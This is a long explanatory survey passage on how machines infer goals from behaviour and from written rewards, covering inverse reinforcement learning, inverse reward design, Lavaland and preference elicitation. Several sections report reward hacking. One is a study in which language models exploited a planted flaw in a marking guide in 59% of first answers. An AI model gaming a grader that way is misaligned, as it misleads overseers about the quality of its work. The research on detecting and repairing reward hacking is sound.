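Expected value depends on the scale of the rewards but not on their zero point. Suppose a minute matters a quarter as much to an owner who minds the lawn as to one who does not. Crossing then gains 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average and loses 0.3 × 17/4, or about 1.3, so the robot should cross. The robot could not learn this ratio from either owner's choices, because multiplying all of a person's rewards by the same positive number leaves every preference unchanged. Minimax regret also depends on the scale.

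Philosophers have the same problem with moral theories. Suppose someone gives equal probability to utilitarianism and to a theory that forbids killing, and can save five people by killing one. To average the two verdicts, they must know whether four extra deaths are worse according to the first theory than a killing is according to the second. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, devotes a chapter to such comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) shows how the same problem arises for machines that average rewards. If one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight, and some theories may have no common unit.

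The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling each theory so that the gap between its best and worst available options is the same. For the delivery robot, the gaps of 3 and 17 would then count equally, and the robot would cross because the owner probably does not mind. But adding a 25-minute detour would change this decision, even though nobody would take the detour. It widens the first gap to 20 and leaves the second at 17, so the 3 minutes lost on the road count for much less, and the robot takes the road.

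Another proposal gives every theory's values the same variance across all possible options, which requires some way of weighting infinitely many options. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this and other methods that avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

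A more modest approach is to find something that has equal value under each theory. The delivery example uses minutes to measure the owner's dislike of crossing, assuming that a minute matters equally in both cases. This is reasonable when the possible reward functions differ on only one item. It does not help with utilitarian and Kantian ethics, which may have no item of equal value under both.

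## What does behaviour reveal about goals?

Rudolf Kalman posed the basic problem of inverse optimal control in 1964, when he asked under what conditions a given controller is optimal for some cost. For the drone, the answer takes one line. The deviation from its path follows next x = a·x + u, the controller applies u = −k·x, and each step costs qx² + ru². If the controller minimises the total cost, then

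q/r = k/(a − k) − a·k

With a = 1.1 and k = 0.70, the ratio is about 1, which matches the weights used to design that controller. The ratio is positive only if k is between 0.19 and 1.1. A gain of 1.3 also keeps the drone stable, but it makes the drone overshoot at every step and isn't optimal for any cost function of this form.

The formula recovers only the ratio, because doubling both weights leaves the controller unchanged. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same is true of every linear-quadratic controller. Most studies avoid this ambiguity by fixing the effort weights in advance. Cao and colleagues instead take the penalties for deviations as known and recover the effort weights. The answer is unique only if no fixed combination of the commands is always zero. If two motors always push equally hard, for example, an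 observer cannot tell how heavily the engineer penalised unequal effort.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the same problem for MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the simplest case, the observer knows the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's whole policy π, and the reward depends only on the state. The policy is optimal if

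Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

where V(s′) is the value of following the policy from s′ onwards. In words, no other action leads to a better future. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition from the Bellman equation. V is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the conditions are linear inequalities, and they usually leave many possible reward functions.

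The delivery robot could learn about its owner this way. On a dry day, the lawn takes 5 minutes and the road takes 8. If the owner walks by road and always chooses the best route, crossing the lawn must bother the owner at least as much as 3 minutes of delay. If the road is closed one day and the owner crosses the lawn to avoid a 25-minute detour, crossing must bother the owner no more than 20 minutes of delay would. Any value from 3 to 20 minutes is consistent with both choices.

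A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequalities because it makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. Ng and Russell therefore prefer reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. A linear program can find such functions. This excludes the zero reward, but we have no particular reason to expect a person's real goals to be the ones that make the margin widest.

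Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Without discounting, this could mean a bonus of 10 for entering the garden and a penalty of 10 for leaving it. The additions cancel, so the best route stays the same. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that neither shaping nor multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes the optimal policy. A machine that plans with a single recovered reward function can ignore both, but scale matters if it averages several reward functions. Other differences change the best policy, though perhaps only in situations that the demonstrator never faced.

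### Noisy choices

People do not always choose the best option. A common model of *noisy rational choice* gives each action the probability

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over the available actions b, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The number β describes how careful the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best action.

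Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning combines this formula with a prior over reward functions:

P(R|choices) ∝ P(R) × (the product of P(a|s) over the observed choices, if R is the reward)

Suppose again that there is a 0.3 probability that the owner minds crossing the lawn as much as a 20-minute delay. The robot then sees the owner take the road once on a dry day. If β is 0.5 per minute, an owner who does not mind would take the road only 18% of the time, so the probability that the owner minds rises to 0.70. If β is 0.1, the owner chooses more carelessly. An owner who does not mind would then take the road 43% of the time, so the same walk is weaker evidence and the probability rises only to 0.46.

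*Maximum causal entropy* inverse reinforcement learning derives noisy choice differently. It selects the most random policy among those that encounter each feature of the environment as often as the demonstrator does. The algorithm starts with guessed reward weights and computes the policy they imply. If that policy crosses the lawn on half its trips and the demonstrator does so on only 12%, the algorithm lowers the weight on the lawn and recomputes the policy. "Causal" means that only randomness in the agent's own choices counts. Rewarding randomness in the environment as well would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

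If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature counts receives exactly as much reward as the demonstrator, even if the learned weights are wrong. This guarantee does not extend to other environments. The Bayesian method keeps track of all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations, but it requires a lot of computation. Gleave and Toyer report that by 2022 it had worked only in fairly simple environments, while maximum-entropy methods had scaled to simulated robots.

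Both approaches have trouble telling whether a person has a strong preference or chooses carefully. Suppose the owner takes the road on 88% of dry days. The odds are about 7.3 to 1, or roughly e², so β times the road's advantage must equal about 2. The owner could be careless, with β = 0.1 and an advantage of 20 minutes, or careful, with β = 1 and an advantage of 2 minutes. Crossing the lawn is as bad as 23 minutes of delay in the first case and 5 minutes in the second. When the road is closed, a robot that estimates 23 minutes will take the 25-minute detour, while one that estimates 5 will cross the lawn.

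Watching more dry days of the same kind would not help distinguish the careful owner from the careless one. But if roadworks lengthen the trip by road to 10 minutes, the careful owner should start crossing the lawn half the time, while the careless one should still take the road on 86% of days. This test assumes that β stays the same and that rewards are measured in a fixed unit, here minutes. Without a fixed unit, doubling every reward and halving β would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged.

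### Choosing informative environments

An observer who can change the environment can learn more about a demonstrator's goals without waiting for it to change by chance. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests a method that selects each new environment using earlier demonstrations. For every candidate environment, the method finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under the current posterior over rewards. It then shows the demonstrator the environment where this minimum expected regret is highest, because uncertainty about the reward does the most harm there.

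In one experiment, a demonstrator walked through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always went to the same goal, so the learner could not find the other two, however often it watched. The new method moved the walls, and after three mazes with two demonstrations each, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. It did not achieve this when the walls were placed at random, partly because some of those mazes had no way through.

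Harder tests used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies. Each method was given 50 demonstrations. The table shows the results in environments where the demonstrator had never acted. A random policy scores 0, and a policy that matches the demonstrator scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying actions directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | **71** | 53 | 52 | 22 |
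| Hopper | 52 | **56** | 34 | −6 |
| Half-cheetah | 35 | **40** | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | **130** |

On the hopper and half-cheetah, random environments worked about as well as deliberately chosen ones, so much of the benefit came simply from varying the environments. On the swimmer, copying movements without inferring a reward worked best, because the copied movements happened to work under changed conditions.

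The method assumes that the demonstrator knows each new environment. A person who has not noticed that a wall has moved may head for a dead end, and the learner would take this as evidence that the dead end is attractive.

### Goals or irrationality?

Noisy choice is only one way people fall short of their goals. An observer who does not know how a person makes decisions must infer both the reward function and the *planner*, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine this pair. Unlike the uncertainty about β in the roadworks example, this uncertainty remains even if the observer sees the person act in every possible environment.

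A referee's report published by NIPS (2018) describes an especially awkward case where the planner optimises the exact opposite of the true reward. The owner who takes the road may dislike crossing the lawn and choose well, or may love crossing it and always choose the worst route. Reversing the signs of both β and the rewards in the noisy-choice formula for a single decision leaves every probability unchanged.

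Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable preference for simple explanations is not enough to rule out the second explanation, because it cannot separate the true pair from others that would lead a machine to serve the person's real goals very badly. A pair and its sign-reversed opposite, for example, are almost equally simple, since a short extra instruction turns a description of one into a description of the other. Real human planning, with all its biases, may well take longer to describe than some false alternatives.

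*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares this with physics. If two physical theories will always make identical predictions, an engineer can use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a robot serving that person would keep off the lawn under one account and run across it under the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann's answer is that the observer needs simple "normative" assumptions, which observation cannot supply. One reply to their result is that these assumptions can be very modest. To rule out the reversed explanation, the observer need only assume that people usually choose the better option when the choice is easy, which hardly anyone would deny. Another reply is that the observer can learn how people's behaviour relates to their goals from examples in which the goals are already known, although someone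 must first decide what the people in those examples wanted.

These replies reduce the problem but do not remove it. Someone who smokes every day and says they want to quit may mainly want to smoke, or may want to quit and keep giving in. Assuming that nobody always acts against their own goals does not settle which is true, and a machine meant to help the smoker needs to know.

### Choices depend on beliefs too

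People act on what they believe about the world, so an observer who misjudges their beliefs will also misjudge their goals. The engineer who gave the drone a gain of 0.70 believed that a = 1.1. An observer who thought the engineer believed a = 1.4 would estimate q/r to be less than 0.03 instead of 1, and would conclude that the engineer cared about almost nothing except saving effort.

The owner's route is ambiguous in the same way. Wet grass adds 10 minutes to the lawn route. If the owner thinks that the grass is wet with probability w, and dislikes crossing as much as c minutes of delay, then taking the road shows only that

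c + 10w ≥ 3

An owner who puts the chance of wet grass at 0.3 or more would take the road without minding the lawn at all.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that a person's uncertainty can make their goals easier to infer, although one might expect the opposite. The result applies to *inverse decision theory*, in which an observer watches someone make repeated yes-or-no decisions and infers how that person weighs wrongly saying yes against wrongly saying no.

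In the main example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. If a patient is having a heart attack with probability q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) with treatment and (1 − c)q without it. The doctor should treat when q is at least c. If the doctor treats a patient whose risk is 15% and sends home one whose risk is 8%, then c is between 0.08 and 0.15.

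With perfect tests, q would always be 0 or 1. Every doctor would treat exactly the sick patients, whatever the value of c, and no number of observations would reveal it. When there is enough uncertainty, the observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, from

ln(2/δ) / (p·ε)

decisions, where p measures how common patients with a risk close to c are. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p = 1 and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the number is 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. As with the roadworks, the informative choices are the close ones.

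The result extends to some imperfect doctors. If the observer knows that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the same number of decisions is enough, with the risks recalculated from those two measurements. An observer who does not know which measurements the doctor ignores can still find c under an extra technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

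All of this requires the observer to know how risks relate to symptoms, and the doctor to judge the risks correctly from the data he or she uses. A doctor who thinks every risk is twice its real size, and whose c is 0.2, will start treating patients at a true risk of 10%. The observer will put c at 0.1 and conclude that the doctor worries more about missed heart attacks than he or she does.

### Inferring beliefs, biases and goals together

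Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer false beliefs and temptation along with preferences. They model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Someone with k = 1 per day prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, this person will change their mind and take the $100.

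In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Her path makes sense if she preferred the café and failed to foresee the temptation, but little sense if she simply wanted one or the other. Beth, who does foresee the temptation, takes a longer route around the shop. But an observer who knows that a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed must also consider that she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

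The program computes a joint posterior over preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts, whereas the full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. That probability is close to even, and it would be higher if the prior gave less weight to very noisy choices.

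When the researchers showed paths like Alice's and Beth's to 120 people, explanations based on temptation got the highest ratings. This suggests that the model's inferences are similar to those people make about one another. It does not show that the inferences are correct, because Alice and Beth are figures on a grid with no real preferences to check against.

Another way to separate goals from beliefs is to ask people to choose between short recordings of behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it taking a single step left, away from the treasure, and another shows it taking two steps towards it. Someone who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around may prefer the step to the left. A learner that assumes correct beliefs would conclude that there is something valuable on the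 left. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by

r₀ + r₁ + … + V(final state)

where the rewards express the person's goals and V expresses how well the person expects things to go afterwards. The false belief then appears in V and not in the rewards. Comparing two clips that end in the same state shows how this can work, because V cancels and the choice depends on the rewards alone.

They prove that if the person's choices follow from one consistent picture of the future, any reward function that, combined with some V, fits those choices also ranks complete futures as the person would. The picture may be false, but in it each clip must have only a temporary effect on what follows. Their proof deals with preferences over all possible clips, far more than anyone could collect.

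Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, inferred preferences and planning errors together from real choices, though these were made by language models rather than people. The models played three games in which private gain conflicts with a shared interest, such as preserving a common resource. A player who takes too much may be selfish, or may have failed to think beyond the current round. The researchers therefore estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated how strongly it discounted the future, how often it looked only one step ahead, and how prone it was to repeat itself or choose at random.

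The joint estimates predicted new choices better than a version that assumed optimal planning, and estimates from one game were somewhat predictive in the others. Preferences measured with 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the games.

Good predictions alone cannot show that the inferred weights are correct, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give. But the researchers could also check the weights in this experiment against their instructions, which had told the models which of 24 sets of priorities to adopt. The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions, with discrepancies that varied between models and games. A discrepancy could mean that the model did not follow its instructions or that the estimate is wrong, and the choices alone do not show which.

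## How should a machine interpret the reward function it is given?

Writing a reward function is a choice, and a machine can learn from it as it would from any other behaviour. Suppose an engineer expects a robot to cross only dirt and grass. The engineer rewards it for reaching a target, subtracts 1 for each step and a little more for each cell of grass, and does not mention lava. The engineer probably left lava out because none of the test maps contained any, but a robot that takes this reward function literally will treat lava as harmless.

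Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed *inverse reward design* to make this kind of inference. They assume that designers tend to write a proxy reward that produces good behaviour, judged by the true reward, in the environments they had in mind. The proxy is therefore good evidence about the true reward in those environments but poor evidence about it in others. They compare this to conversation, where a listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

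### From the written reward to the true one

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells crossed. Let w be the true weights and v the weights in the proxy. Let F(v) list how often, on average, a robot that plans with v encounters each feature in the training environment. The true value of its behaviour is then w·F(v). As in the model of noisy choice, designers are more likely to write proxies that lead to better behaviour:

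P(v|w) = exp(β w·F(v)) / Z(w)

where β describes how careful the designer is. By Bayes' rule, the posterior over the true weights is

P(w|v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·F(v)) / Z(w)

For example, suppose that on the training map the robot can cross two cells of grass or take a dirt path that is 4 steps longer. The true cost of a grass cell is either 1 or 5, with equal probability, so crossing is better by 2 if the cost is 1 and worse by 6 if it is 5. The designer's proxy sends the robot along the dirt path. If half of all possible proxies would do so and β is 0.5, a designer would write such a proxy with probability 0.27 when grass costs 1 and 0.95 when it costs 5. The probability that grass costs 5 rises to 0.78. A penalty of 3 would lead to the same inference as a penalty of 300, because both keep the robot off the grass.

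The *normalising constant* Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·F(u)) over every proxy u that the designer could have written. Without it, the posterior would favour reward functions that give high values to everything. If a candidate reward function awards 100 extra points on every route, the numerator and Z(w) both grow by a factor of exp(100β), which cancels. Calculating Z(w) exactly is usually impossible, because every term requires planning with a different proxy and there may be infinitely many proxies.

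Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The simpler one draws a random sample of proxies, plans with each, and adds up only their terms. They found that including the candidate w in the sample helped, probably because planning with w produces the best behaviour for w and so contributes one of the largest terms.

The other approximation sums over possible paths instead of possible proxies:

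Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w·φ(path)))^β

where φ(path) lists the features along a path. This gives the same posterior as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with β demonstrations. In effect, the robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, treats the result as though the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from that.

### A shortcut across lava

If the training maps contain no lava, the lava weight affects neither w·F(v) nor Z(w), so the proxy provides no evidence about it. If weights of −10, 0 and +1 were equally likely before the robot saw the proxy, they are still equally likely afterwards, even though the proxy implies a weight of 0. Suppose the robot then finds a shortcut that crosses one cell of lava and saves 4 steps, worth 1 each.

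| Lava weight used in planning | Value of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as written | 4 | Cross |
| −3, the posterior mean | 1 | Cross |
| −10, the worst case | −6 | Go round |

Planning with the average still takes the robot across the lava, so the inference has to be combined with cautious planning.

The conclusion would be different if the designer had tested the robot on a map with this shortcut, watched it cross the lava and kept the weight at 0. With β = 0.5 and half of all proxies leading the robot across the lava, the probability of −10 would fall from one third to under 3%. The robot therefore needs to know which environments the designer considered, as well as the reward function the designer wrote.

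Even then, a worst-case planner would refuse to cross if any of its sampled reward functions had a weight of −10. The chance of this is about 23% with 10 samples and over 90% with 100, so the robot's caution partly depends on the number of samples, which has nothing to do with lava. Brown, Niekum and Petrik largely avoid this problem by averaging over the worst cases that make up a fixed share of the samples.

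### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in *Lavaland*, a grid on which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot observes | What goes wrong in the test |
|---|---|---|
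| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | The proxy's lava weight is arbitrary, because training had no lava |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, which depend on the terrain | The proxy gives lava an arbitrary value |
| Classifier | A program's verdict on whether each cell is dirt, grass or target | The program has no category for lava |

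In the first two conditions, the researchers chose the proxy at random. In the other two, they valued a target cell at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. For raw observations, they fitted a linear formula to these values using 1,000 example cells. They compared their method with taking the proxy literally, measuring the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

Inverse reward design reduced both side effects and reward hacking. In the reward-hacking condition, weights on either sensor could explain the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The method did about as well when the robot used raw observations and had no indicator for lava.

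The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The classifier had to label each lava cell as something familiar, and had a good chance of labelling at least one as a target. Classification is also non-linear, which made it harder for the robot to find a linear reward that matched the training behaviour and to estimate its uncertainty about that reward correctly.

Choosing the worst reward function separately at each step worked better than choosing one for the whole path, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because they had only a rough sample of the posterior. Suppose each sampled function has a one in ten chance of heavily penalising any given terrain. If these chances are independent, only about one function in a thousand penalises three unfamiliar terrains at once. Planning for the whole path needs such a function to penalise all three, whereas step-by-step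 planning can use a different function for each terrain. Better sampling might therefore remove much of the advantage, though the step-by-step version would still be more cautious.

These experiments did not test how people write reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the designer's errors as independent and random, but acknowledge that real designers may make systematic ones. Inference also requires planning many times, which limits the method to small problems.

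The method also needs its hypotheses to include a good approximation of the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. If the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red, a linear reward must value yellow at the sum of its values for red and green, because yellow light is a mixture of the two. It therefore cannot reward the target while penalising both grass and lava.

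Since the cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

Designers usually tune one reward function until it works in all their test environments, and a change that fixes one environment can break another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment. The robot multiplies the likelihoods of these proxies to get a single posterior over the true reward, then plans with the posterior mean.

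In one study, 30 online participants adjusted sliders to set the rewards for five grid maps. Across this study and another with a robot arm, designing for one environment at a time took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret in new environments. The benefit was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. The researchers showed participants in the grid study the desired path and asked them to reproduce it, so the results concern turning a known goal into numbers rather than deciding what the goal should be.

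*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposes asking the designer to choose from a small set of reward functions. In its example, a traveller wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights until the program picks a $7 non-stop flight over a $6 flight with a stop. She never penalises overnight flights, because the program has not wrongly chosen one. Ordinary inverse reward design infers that the $7 flight was best but not how she feels about the others. The active version offers her two reward functions, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

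The program estimates how much each question would reveal about the true reward and selects the most informative one. In tests where simulated designers repeatedly chose from small, randomly selected sets, regret fell below that of ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Larger sets were better at first, because they quickly identified the best behaviour in training. But Mindermann and colleagues admit that their method cannot learn the weight of something absent from the training environment, such as lava.

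A robot can look for the missing situations itself. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes new environments and asks the designer to revise the proxy reward for each one. It chooses the environment it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar idea, except that the person demonstrates behaviour instead of writing a reward.

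He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with a reward based on six features such as progress and distance from other vehicles. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or by how crowded the roads were. The most useful environments often looked easy. For example, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

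In a study with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution, the method's reward functions also led to the fewest violations of seven driving rules, such as not crashing and not leaving the road. The rules missed some of the failures the experts considered worst, including near misses.

The designer still has to provide the set of environments the robot chooses from. If none of them contains lava, the robot cannot ask about lava. He and Dragan acknowledge that a car may fail in unexpected ways if real roads differ drastically from those in the set.

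### When the proxy is bad even in training

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy works reasonably well in the training environment. If a car trained to keep traffic fast blocks a motorway on-ramp and the designer does not notice, the method will treat blocking the ramp as evidence of what the designer wanted.

Designers can make such mistakes because they misunderstand what the machine will do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, use the written reward to infer what behaviour the user expected, and ask the user questions when needed. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) looks for subgoals that users left out because they and the machine understand the task differently. Both approaches try to infer the user's beliefs about the machine as well as the user's goals.

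Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy reward and learn a correction to add to it. They ask for comparisons between the behaviour that the current reward produces and that of a reference policy, such as an older controller. The learning rule discourages changes where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the rule favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising it for the preferred one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve proxies that reward some behaviour too highly. On several reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, though the comparisons came from simulated judges.

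A machine can also plan cautiously without working out how the designer chose the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r in the situations that a reference policy visits. They then plan for the worst reward function that fits this assumption. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and the proxy has a mean of zero, a new policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

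r·m − √(1 − r²) × √(D − m²)

where m is the new policy's average proxy reward and D measures how much its behaviour differs from the reference policy's. With r = 0.8, a policy with m = 1 and D = 2 guarantees an improvement of 0.2. A policy with m = 2 and D = 13 earns twice as much proxy reward, but its guarantee is −0.2, so it could be worse than the reference policy.

The true reward could be arbitrarily bad in places the reference policy never visits, so the agent avoids them, much as the Lavaland robot avoids lava. In five test environments, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalises departures from the reference policy. It also did better on average over a large range of correlations. Someone still has to choose r, and the proxy alone is not enough to determine it.

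### Language models as interpreters

A language model trained on text about lava could infer that a designer would want a robot to avoid it. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses this kind of general knowledge to apply a learned reward to unfamiliar objects, though it starts from demonstrations rather than a written reward. A language model compares what a person did with other possible behaviour and describes the likely intention, such as packing art supplies. When the robot later encounters modelling clay, the model treats it like the paintbrush in the demonstrations. A program that matches objects by appearance might instead treat a dish scrubber like the paintbrush, and one that matches them by similar words might choose a toothbrush. *GIFT* did better than both alternatives in four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects.

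This could help with the Lavaland robot's tendency to avoid good things that are unfamiliar. But the language model provides a single intention and decides only whether each object is relevant to that intention. If the model guesses wrong, the robot has no remaining uncertainty to make it cautious.

*RDA* (2026) describes a system that takes a text or video instruction and searches for the reward function whose trained policy best matches that instruction according to a scoring rule. This can spare the designer from choosing weights, but the result is limited by the quality of the scoring rule.

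Language models can also revise the written goals they are given. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) gave models writing tasks and a marking guide with a planted flaw, a piece of code that assigned full marks to any answer containing a certain word. The models used the word in 59% of their first answers. Gallego then had each model explain why its answer was good under the guide, rewrite the guide, and answer again. The rate fell to 3.2%, compared with an average of 42% when he told the models not to exploit the guide. In a smaller test with two coding agents, rewriting the instructions reduced the rate from 69% to zero.

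A planted line of code is much easier to notice than an omission because it looks out of place. The lava problem is harder to notice because nothing in the engineer's reward function looks wrong.

Filling in omissions also requires a judgement about the person who wrote the instruction. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested this with a building task in which some instructions left out details. One simulated speaker expected the listener to fill them in from context, and three language models did so 89% to 98% of the time. With another speaker, who meant the instructions literally, the models were less certain of their answers but still tended to fill in the missing details, even after frequent mistakes.

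## How can a machine act on preferences it has only partly learned?

People can answer only a limited number of questions about what they want, so a machine that works for them has to decide what to ask, when to stop, and how to act when it still does not know some of their preferences. Economists and computer scientists were studying these problems long before AI alignment became a field.

### Discovering one's own tastes

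In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed *adaptive utility*, a theory of people who do not fully know their own preferences. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) illustrates it with someone who has often eaten apples but never a banana.

Suppose an apple is worth 6 to this person, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1. Under the theory, the banana is worth its average value, 5.5, so someone buying a single lunch should take the apple. Someone buying two lunches should try the banana first. If it turns out to be worth 10, they can have another, and if not, they can switch to an apple. The expected total is 5.5 + (10 + 6)/2 = 13.5, compared with 12 for two apples.

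The calculation is the same as for the robot that tries an unknown gate, except that here the person is learning about a taste, which stays fixed. There is some evidence that people behave this way. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy what currently looks best.

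### Choosing what to ask

In *preference elicitation*, a machine learns a user's preferences by asking questions. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats the user's utility function as the hidden state of a POMDP. At each step the machine either asks a question, which carries a penalty, or stops and makes its decision.

A typical question is a *standard gamble*, in which the user chooses between getting some outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, a user who prefers the certain outcome gives it a utility of at least p. The model allows for users who sometimes answer wrongly.

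An earlier method by Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr evaluated each question on its own and stopped when none was expected to improve the decision enough to justify asking it. One of Boutilier's examples shows how this can fail. Six outcomes form a circle, and the user likes two neighbouring ones (utility about 0.95) and dislikes the rest (about 0.05). The machine does not know which two the user likes. It can choose any neighbouring pair and get one of the two outcomes at random, or take a safe seventh outcome with a utility of about 0.75.

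A pair chosen without asking any questions is worth only 0.35 on average. One answer leaves at least two possible pairs, and choosing between them blindly is worth 0.725, which is still less than the value of the safe outcome. A method that values questions one at a time therefore asks nothing. But two or three correct answers would identify the right pair and raise the value to 0.95, and each question subtracts only 0.02. A POMDP planner takes later questions into account, so it starts asking. However, Boutilier could solve the problem only approximately, and the program sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

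Averaging over utility functions raises the same problem of scale as averaging over moral theories, and Boutilier (2003) warns that the resulting decisions are sensitive to how each function is scaled. One remedy is to assume that the same outcomes are best and worst under every function, and to fix their utilities at 1 and 0.

### Minimax regret with unknown rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, do without probabilities. Their machine knows the transition probabilities of an MDP, but only an upper and a lower limit for the reward of each action in each state. It looks for the policy π that minimises

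the maximum of V(π′, R) − V(π, R) over all policies π′ and all reward functions R within the limits

If this maximum is 3, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 3, whatever the true rewards are.

Dynamic programming does not suit this problem, because it would let an adversary set the rewards independently at each stage. The algorithm instead keeps a short list of reward functions and finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret over that list. It then searches all allowed reward functions for the one under which this policy has the most regret, adds it to the list, and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. Exact search is feasible only for small MDPs, but a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

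The search also helps the machine choose its next question, because it produces a rival policy, the one that would beat the current policy by the most. For each state and action, the algorithm multiplies the width of the reward's range by how often the current policy or the rival takes that action in that state, whichever is greater. It picks the state and action with the largest product and asks whether their reward is above the middle of its range, so either answer halves the range.

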